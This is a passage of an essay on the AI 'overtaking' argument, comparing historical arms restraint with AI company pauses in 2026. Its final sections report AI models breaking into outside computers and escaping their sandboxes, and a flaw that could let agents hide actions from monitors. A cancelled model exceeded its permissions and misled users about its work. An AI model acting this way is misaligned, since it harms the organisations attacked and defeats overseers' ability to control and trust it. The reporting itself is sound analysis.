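State newspapers were more suspicious of the motive. In the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that American companies had become nervous because Chinese models were improving fast. He predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." This is the American argument in reverse, since each side expects the other to exploit its restraint and takes the other's call for restraint as a trick.

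*China Daily* also saw an attempt to hold China back, but it was more open to cooperation and wanted the two countries to work together on dangers that neither can manage alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper comparing the American proposal to a club that writes its rules before it announces the guest list. Two Chinese government agencies have warned that AI might go beyond human control. China's minister of state security also called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. However, KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold others back.

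The replies contained neither an offer to slow down nor a threat to speed up while the Americans waited. Public statements like these are weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but they do show what it would ask for. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would want to know what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington restricted its access to computing power. Amodei thinks the restrictions allow the United States to slow down without losing its lead, while Beijing sees them as proof that the slowdown is aimed at China. The restrictions that protect the American lead therefore make China less likely to match American restraint.

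### Why no lead feels large enough

Qian, the GovAI researcher who asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, argues that the problem is more psychological than technical. Qian thinks Americans who are anxious about losing pick out evidence that confirms their fear, and mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capabilities, and individual examples for the general picture.

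Statements by American officials give the argument some support. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* opens with clips in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States must keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the country cannot lose. If neither a small lead nor a large one would allow a slowdown, the size of the lead doesn't determine whether to slow down. The missile gap ended in much the same way. The case for building more American missiles was at first that the United States was behind, and after 1961 it was that the Soviets might catch up.

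To test the fear of being overtaken, Qian examines several supposed Chinese advantages, including talent. Well-known researchers have returned from the United States to run Chinese laboratories, but such moves don't appear to be a trend. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less freedom to try out ideas.

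These figures are good evidence against a mass return, but they don't count the researchers who trained in China and never left. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek has stayed within months of the frontier with that small team, so a few exceptional people may matter more than the total. Qian's narrower conclusion, that migration is unlikely to change the balance during a time-limited slowdown, is safer than the general claim that China lacks talent.

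Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China generates less per person than the United States. The per-person figure is irrelevant because a data centre draws on the total supply. The better argument, that electricity cannot replace chips, holds only while China is short of chips. If export controls failed or Chinese chip factories caught up, cheap and plentiful electricity could become an advantage.

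Data is Qian's most convincing example. Developers in both countries begin with much the same training material, most of it Western, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web and Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep their content from outsiders and from each other. China's huge population and extensive surveillance therefore don't provide the endless supply that many people expect. This material also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training, the stage that uses it, will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. The specialised data for later training is scarcer in China, though developers who wait can get it more cheaply.

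Some people in China also fear that their rival has a hidden advantage. One speaker in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* suspected that American companies have more advanced systems internally than they show the public. He had better grounds for suspicion than most Americans who worry about secret Chinese progress, because American companies do hold finished models back for months.

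Some people want a larger lead for reasons other than anxiety. Anthropic's *2028* paper argues that a lead of a few months offers little security and one of 12 to 24 months offers much more. Someone who believes that can consistently think seven months is too little. Amodei also has an answer to Qian's question, since he would let American companies slow down now, by up to the length of their lead. A different objection to his position is that he also wants to keep that lead "as large as possible", and a company can always find another reason to lengthen it before using it to slow down.

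People who want a longer lead before slowing down could answer Qian's criticism by saying in advance how many months of lead would be enough, who would measure it and how much they would then slow down. The Manhattan Project had no such rule, so when the news from Strasbourg arrived, each scientist had to decide whether the reason for joining still applied, and almost all stayed.

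## What happened when states held back, or refused to?

Five years after learning that Germany had no atomic bomb, the American government asked several of the atomic scientists whether it should build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. They advised against it, but President Truman overruled them. This is a well-documented case of a country in the lead considering restraint and rejecting it.

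States did hold back in four other cases: the naval treaty of 1922, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and the nuclear cuts of 1991. In three of these cases, a rival later withdrew from the treaty, resumed testing or cheated. How each case bears on the overtaking argument depends on who led and by how much, whether the rival followed, what the restrained side lost, and what made restraint possible.

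### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite a form of hydrogen, and adding more hydrogen makes the explosion larger. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists about a crash programme to build one. All eight members present, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, opposed the programme, although they saw a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

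To the argument that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb anyway, six of the advisers replied that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. These six wanted the United States to refuse unconditionally to build the weapon, and hoped this would set an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. The whole committee also recommended faster work on smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield and on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient.

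The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop them. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the meeting on 31 January 1950 at which Truman approved the programme lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, his advisers nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

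The weakest part of the advisers' case was the hope that Stalin would follow an American example. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see why he would, and according to the essay, Oppenheimer and his allies never gave a solid reason. Andrei Sakharov, who helped invent the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for either a trick or stupidity, and would have pressed on either way.

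The Soviets had certainly started work on the hydrogen bomb before Truman decided. Goncharov, a veteran of the Soviet programme who became its historian, dates the first proposal to September 1945. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders added a second team in 1948 because reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs convinced them that the Americans were working intensively on the bomb, though the American work had never had high priority. The Soviets also reacted to Truman's directive. Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates* that a top-level committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of it, and that the government ordered a full programme on 26 February. The American decision probably hurried a project that would have gone ahead without it.

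These were the main tests that followed.

| Date | Country | Explosive power | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States ("Mike") | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb, too bulky to be a practical weapon |
| November 1952 | United States ("King") | 0.5 megatons | Very large atomic bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union ("Layer Cake") | 0.4 megatons | Partly fusion, small enough for an aircraft |
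| 1 March 1954 | United States ("Bravo") | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb of a practical design |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | Over 1 megaton | True hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb about 37 months before the Soviets tested theirs, or 21 months before if the count starts with a practical American design. An aircraft could already carry the Soviet Layer Cake of 1953, so some people would call the Soviets first. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts the Layer Cake's power at 20 times that of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. But the United States had tested a slightly larger atomic bomb nine months earlier, so the Layer Cake gave the Soviets no new ability to destroy.

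### What would waiting have cost?

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975), first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumes that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, as they did. The United States would have detected the fusion in it and begun a crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's order to the Mike test. York allows 25 to 32 months for the later one, because American scientists would have had better computers and results from the boosted bombs. That puts the first American hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

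In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and the United States would have tested its own between two months earlier and five months later. That gap would have meant little, because it usually takes several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. In the case York thinks most probable, the Soviets, without an American test to spur them on, would not have had a hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958, and the United States would have waited and still had one first.

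So by York's estimate, restraint would have lost the United States at most its three-year lead. It is hard to name anything the country achieved with that lead, since it already had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. But Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who had pushed hardest for the bomb, thought that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up. York's dates make that very unlikely, but they rest on assumptions that are open to challenge.

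Goncharov supports York's view that the Soviets needed American tests to find the right design. A true hydrogen bomb works in two stages, in which radiation from an atomic explosion compresses the fusion fuel before it ignites. Soviet physicists already had the general idea of using one explosion to compress another, but many doubted that it could work. Goncharov writes that the Bravo test of March 1954 convinced them that an effective method existed, and they found it within weeks. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews, in an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) that first appeared in 1990, go further and argue that fallout from the Mike test may have revealed the compression itself. They found that British scientists learned the secret from the debris of the Soviet test of 1955.

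*The Riddle of the Third Idea* finds no document showing that anyone in the Soviet programme drew the lesson from Bravo that Goncharov describes. It suggests that Sakharov reached the idea on his own after the older designs had come to a dead end. If that is right, American restraint would have delayed the Soviets less and York's worst case becomes more likely, though even that case ended in rough equality.

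York also had the benefit of hindsight. The Layer Cake would have warned the Americans 27 months before the Soviets tested a true hydrogen bomb, but nobody in 1950 could have counted on that warning. If the Soviets had gone straight to a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, an American programme that began the next day would have needed until at least the end of 1957, by York's own figures. The American design also depended on an idea that the physicist Hans Bethe called a stroke of genius, and no government can plan when such an idea will come. In the meantime, the United States would have had to rely on the committee's claim that atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, which is plausible but which few presidents would have wanted to test.

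The essay in The New York Review of Books accepts York's technical case but rejects the political one, because a president who had refused to build the bomb and then faced a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered enormous political damage, whatever the military balance. The essay argues that Truman chose rightly between his two options but should have had a third, which was to propose a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. No country could be sure it had a working hydrogen bomb without testing it, and the United States could detect a large foreign test, as it had in September 1949. Theoretical work could have continued in case the Soviets refused. Fermi and Rabi had set out the core of this idea, but no official asked them to develop it, and it never reached Truman as a proposal.

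### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

Nine years later the superpowers tried something close to it. The United States was still ahead, having conducted more than twice as many nuclear tests as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union acted first, announcing in March 1958, just after it finished a large series of tests, that it was halting testing unilaterally. The National Security Archive says this put Washington under great political pressure. The United States nevertheless conducted more than 70 tests between April and October. The Soviets resumed testing in the autumn, but by early November all three nuclear powers, including Britain, had stopped while their diplomats negotiated in Geneva. No treaty required them to stop, and none of them could inspect the others.

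The halt in testing lasted almost three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of some 50 tests over about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at around 50 megatons. The Soviets had in effect used the negotiations to get ready. Minutes in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* record intelligence official Herbert Scoville's estimate that they had been preparing the logistics since the spring and had kept up vigorous design work since 1958.

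The United States exploded a small device underground two weeks later, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy explained the delay in a speech that March, saying that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. This puts the more open side at a disadvantage in a pause, even if neither side cheats. The State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, from shortly before the Soviet series, could not establish whether the Soviets had tested secretly.

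The lost time did reduce the United States' lead. A panel under Bethe studied the Soviet explosions and concluded, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, that the Soviets were catching up in many areas and had passed the United States in some. In particular, they had greatly increased the explosive power they could get from a bomb of a given weight. Time's *The Atom the Grimmest Meeting* describes the gloom when Kennedy and his advisers discussed the findings.

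However, most of that progress came from the 50 tests, and the Americans could respond with their own, carrying out nearly 100 in 1962. American intelligence agencies had also judged, in a *Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) issued a week after the first explosion, that new designs were very unlikely to change Soviet military strength within the next few months. The moratorium narrowed the American lead in warhead design, but no evidence suggests that it endangered the United States.

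Restraint also brought some political gains, though fewer than its supporters expected. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, argued that the United States could win over non-aligned countries by not responding to the Soviet tests with its own, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. But leaders of those countries were meeting in Belgrade when the Soviets resumed testing, and they criticised Moscow so mildly that Kennedy was furious. A leading country that pauses may therefore be unable to rely on other countries to punish a rival that breaks the pause.

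Efforts to limit testing continued after the collapse. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within seven weeks, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The near-disaster of the Cuban missile crisis had given Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to try again. The negotiators also left out the hardest problem, underground tests, because they had argued for years about how many inspections a ban on them would need.

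The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped most of the fallout from nuclear testing, and each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory. The treaty did far less to slow the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing, nearly all of them underground. Both sides accepted the treaty in large part because they could replace the tests it banned with underground ones.

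### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons completely, without asking other countries for anything in return. The United States had one of the world's most advanced programmes. It had a stockpile and production plants, and had run large outdoor trials for years. Nixon ordered the military to destroy the stockpile and limit its research to defence, and early in 1970 he extended the order to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

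He was giving up little that his generals wanted. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather, and might spread back to the attacker's own troops. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that American research might show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon that could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb. Because the United States already had nuclear weapons, it gained by leaving biological weapons undeveloped, which is the reverse of the usual argument for racing.

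The Soviet Union formally followed its rival's lead. In 1971 it agreed to negotiate on biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. But the convention had no inspection system, and soon afterwards the Soviet government greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

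The deception lasted for almost two decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the authorities blamed bad meat, and many Western scientists found that explanation credible. The West learned the true scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Some Soviet participants thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. Nixon's restraint had been real and public, but people whose work depended on an American threat still did not believe in it, and without inspections they had no good way to check.

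It is harder to say whether the cheating gave the Soviet Union a usable advantage. The Soviets built factories that could have produced anthrax by the tonne, and they worked on making germs resistant to antibiotics. Such weapons could have killed enormous numbers of people in a full-scale war, but the only deaths that historians can firmly attribute to the expanded programme were those of Soviet citizens. The weapons also brought no visible bargaining power, because the Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and it already had thousands of nuclear warheads that could do the same damage faster.

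Even though the rival cheated on a huge scale, Nixon's decision looks sound because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country without them would have had much more to fear from the same deception.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground missiles. It would also remove shorter-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. The previous arms treaty between the two countries had taken nine years to negotiate.

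Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and added a one-year halt to Soviet nuclear tests. Yeltsin extended the cuts in January 1992. Together, the two sides took many thousands of warheads out of service, most within a few years. This is the clearest known case of unilateral restraint by one nuclear power quickly leading another to show restraint too.

The circumstances were unusually favourable. A failed coup in Moscow that August had shown how weak the Soviet government had become, and thousands of its smaller nuclear weapons were spread over republics that might soon be independent. The American government worried more that Moscow would lose track of these weapons than that it would use them, and Gorbachev also worried about losing track of them. The American cuts gave him a reason to order his own forces to bring their weapons home, which made both countries safer.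 The weapons Bush gave up had also lost most of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact collapsed.

The initiatives did not provide for inspections or require the two sides to exchange figures, so neither could check the other's cuts. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished the cuts it had promised, especially in its ground forces. Russia still has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range nuclear warheads, compared with about 200 American ones. That difference has worried NATO, particularly since the invasion of Ukraine, but it is much smaller than the Soviet advantage of 1991.

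Rivals do not typically respond quickly, though, and one that still wants the weapon can use the time to keep working on it. In August 1985 Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it wanted to test new designs and doubted that it could verify a ban. The Soviets kept their moratorium for about 18 months and then resumed testing.

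### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

In 1921, admirals measured a country's naval power mainly by its battleships. Britain had the largest fleet, but the United States was building ships that would match or surpass it, and Japan was spending almost a third of its government budget on its navy. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. In the same speech, he named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return.

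The treaty of February 1922 fixed the total tonnage of such ships in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also stopped nearly all building of new ones for ten years and limited each ship to 35,000 tons. Japan accepted the lower share partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their western Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators, so Hughes knew how much Japan would concede.

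All the signatories saved a great deal of money, and the order of the three largest navies stayed the same. Verification was fairly easy because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could observe.

Competition then moved to the ships that the treaty left out. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no limit on their total, and the navies soon began building cruisers of exactly that declared size. Several Japanese ones secretly exceeded it. The navies agreed on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930, eight years after the treaty. They had also turned some unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed, and by 1941 carriers mattered more than the battleships it had limited.

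Japanese nationalists continued to resent the lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and by the end of 1936 the limits no longer applied to it. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the old maximum size.

The restraint had drawbacks for the countries that kept to it. British shipyards and armour factories closed or lost skilled workers during the years without orders, which slowed later rearmament. The Philippines and Guam were poorly defended when Japan attacked them in 1941. But the United States had not built up to its limits before the mid-1930s, so Congress and the Depression were responsible for much of its weakness. Because Japan withdrew publicly, the United States had several years to respond. Its far larger economy let it outbuild Japan many times over once it tried.

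### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who led | Did the rival follow? | What did restraint cost? | What made it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–55 | United States, by about three years | Nobody held back, and the Soviets sped up | At most the lead, by York's reckoning | Nothing: Truman never received a plan for a test ban |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | United States | Yes, until it was ready to resume | Part of the lead in warhead design | Public pressure, and tests visible from abroad |
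| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States among the leaders | It signed a treaty and cheated | Little, thanks to nuclear deterrence | Low military value |
| Nuclear cuts, 1991 | Soviet Union in numbers | Yes, within eight days | Little, though Russia kept more warheads | Shared fear of losing control of the weapons |
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States | Yes, for about 14 years | Shipbuilding capacity and Pacific defences | Fixed ratios, visible ships and high costs |

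Five cases are too few to show how often restraint succeeds, and historians remember dramatic decisions better than weapons that governments never built. But in these cases, rivals neither always exploited restraint nor reliably copied it, contrary to the two most common claims about it. When rivals cheated or withdrew, the leader usually lost part of its lead but remained secure.

The leaders could accept this because they had other strengths to rely on, such as nuclear weapons in 1969 and a much larger economy in the 1930s. They also gave up mostly things they valued little. The naval treaty is the exception, because the admirals of 1922 thought battleships were decisive, but its limits were mutual and preserved the leaders' rank. In the five cases, no state unilaterally gave up a weapon it believed could decide a war, and Truman refused to when he faced that choice.

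### How AI differs

A president could halt a weapons programme because the government paid for it and was its only customer. Bush's advisers prepared the 1991 cuts in about three weeks. To slow private AI companies, a government would need a law or an agreement with each company.

AI also has enormous commercial value. Battleships and anthrax factories earned nothing, so governments saved money by giving them up. Slowing AI research costs companies business and may reduce a country's economic growth, so people who profit from AI have a reason to lobby against restraint.

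Even the shortest timescales in these cases were long by AI standards. Japan's two years' notice was useful because a battleship took longer to build. Soviet preparations for the 1961 nuclear tests alone took several months, while the average American lead in AI is about seven months. A developer that kept its staff and data centres ready during a pause and then resumed without warning could close much of that gap before its rival had reorganised. Kennedy's complaint about idle scientists also applies to AI, though a company could keep its researchers on safety work.

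Verifying limits on AI training would resemble the biological case more than the nuclear one. Instruments can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of miles away, but not a training run, and the same chips can train a new model or serve ordinary customers. Biopreparat similarly hid its weapons work behind legitimate vaccine research. Data centres are easier to find than biological weapons laboratories, though, because they are large and need a lot of electricity.

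In one respect, AI gives leaders more reason to hold back than the hydrogen bomb did. A stored hydrogen bomb does nothing unless someone uses it, so Truman could treat the danger as coming almost entirely from the other side. An AI system may escape its owner's control, as the anthrax at Sverdlovsk did, so a leader has reason to be cautious even if the rival offers nothing in return. Bush and Gorbachev acted quickly in 1991 because they shared a fear of weapons escaping control, but an attempted coup had just frightened them, and no AI accident has yet frightened governments as much.

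## What happened when AI companies held back?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their training after accidents in which their models broke into other organisations' computers. At other times, companies have finished a model but not released it to the public. These decisions are the closest thing we have to a direct test of the overtaking argument as it applies to companies, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

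### The early cases

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce spam and false news. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, led the research. Two graduates of Brown University trained and published a model of the same size that August, and OpenAI released the full version in November. The delay did OpenAI no visible harm, and its next model, GPT-3, put it well ahead in 2020.

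Google lost more by being cautious. In May 2021 it showed LaMDA, a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject. Google worried about false or offensive answers and about its reputation, so it gave the public no access until a limited trial in August 2022. Two of the project's engineers left in frustration and founded their own chatbot company. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Google hurriedly announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a factual mistake, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought the two engineers back.

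Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. The release of ChatGPT set one off anyway a few months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

These two cases fit the overtaking argument well. Google and Anthropic held back, OpenAI didn't, and the race began anyway. OpenAI gained a famous product that neither company has matched in public recognition. But Google and Anthropic had delayed a release while continuing their research, so they lost attention and customers more than capability. In November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic's best score on the Artificial Analysis index was 65, compared with 62 for OpenAI and 60 for Google, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

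In a smaller case in July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years for the second time that summer. Altman wrote that the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI had good reason to be careful, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Moonshot and Alibaba released strong open-weight models before OpenAI's came out on 5 August, but Chinese developers already led that part of the market, and OpenAI made its money from closed models.

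### Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic's staff were using a Mythos-class model by late February 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic at first shared it only with a small group of partners working on cyber defence. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with stronger safeguards.

In October, Amodei listed this among nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also listed biology safeguards so strict that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

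His claim about Mythos is plausible. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview in some of the US government's tests. For about two months, OpenAI could sell its newest model while most of Anthropic's customers had only the weaker Opus models. But Anthropic still had some of its lead in June. Ben Thompson, who tried Fable after its release, wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that it made GPT-5.5 "feel small and dumb". Anthropic's researchers also had the new model the whole time, so the company gave up part of its lead in commercial products but not necessarily any of its lead in research.

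Anthropic's business did not visibly suffer. By August it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). In November it went public and had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. A company growing that fast can afford to lose some sales, but these figures do not show how many Anthropic lost.

The US government then delayed both companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials found that it had similar capabilities. Anthropic had already lost ground to OpenAI through its voluntary four-month delay, but the government's restrictions on both companies make it harder to tell from the summer's sales figures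 how much.

Holding the model back did not fully prevent unauthorised use. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, through a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. Thompson thought the cautious release was justified, but reported that people had apparently got around Fable's safeguards soon after it came out. The delay still gave defenders a head start. When Anthropic said in early October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, Anthropic's partners had been able to use Mythos for about six months.

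### OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times, and news reports often treated these stops as one pause. Most of them affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes |
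| Two weeks, before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI restarted it |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Training resumed without internet access |
| October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

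Altman said the July break-in at Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyber capability in the company's safety rules, and paused part of the work on it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a frontier company publicly slowed work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

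According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company isolated the computers that run code written by models, tested its defences with simulated attacks, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning that involved tools and used its stronger models. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total.

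It did report that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research compute, which is an upper limit, and compute doubles every 3.25 months, the one-time delay would be just under four weeks. That is about the size of the gaps between some of the leading American companies, so a company that monitored on this scale could lose first place. The true delay should be shorter, because the monitoring covers only part of the research and later versions may use less compute, as Anthropic's second filter against jailbreaks did.

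The August pauses did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. They also did not clearly let Anthropic get ahead, because Anthropic was holding back some of its own work at about the same time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after three incidents, and had also briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks it switched off the riskier practice environments used in reinforcement learning. Most of this training had resumed by the start of September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. The two companies had not agreed to slow down together, and each was responding to accidents with its own models.

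OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities and restarted training after 11 days.

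Outsiders have checked only part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes.

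### The model OpenAI did not release

Near the end of the September pause, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. That independence was part of the problem, because the model did not stay within the limits of its tasks and permissions reliably enough, according to Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, as reported in Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In tests it tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

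OpenAI may use the underlying model for further training, so it did not necessarily waste the work. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release the earlier model. It is unclear whether the new model builds on the cancelled one.

OpenAI lost ground while it had no new flagship model to sell. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second training pause began, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index and initially cost developers less to use. According to figures in Mynavi News, OpenAI's September flagship was at about 57 points by then, three behind Google and eight behind Anthropic.

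With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI moved back ahead of Google but stayed behind Anthropic. The new model cost an average of $4.00 per task on the index, down from $6.24 for its predecessor. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI chose that comparison and did the measuring itself, but the independent index also shows clear progress.

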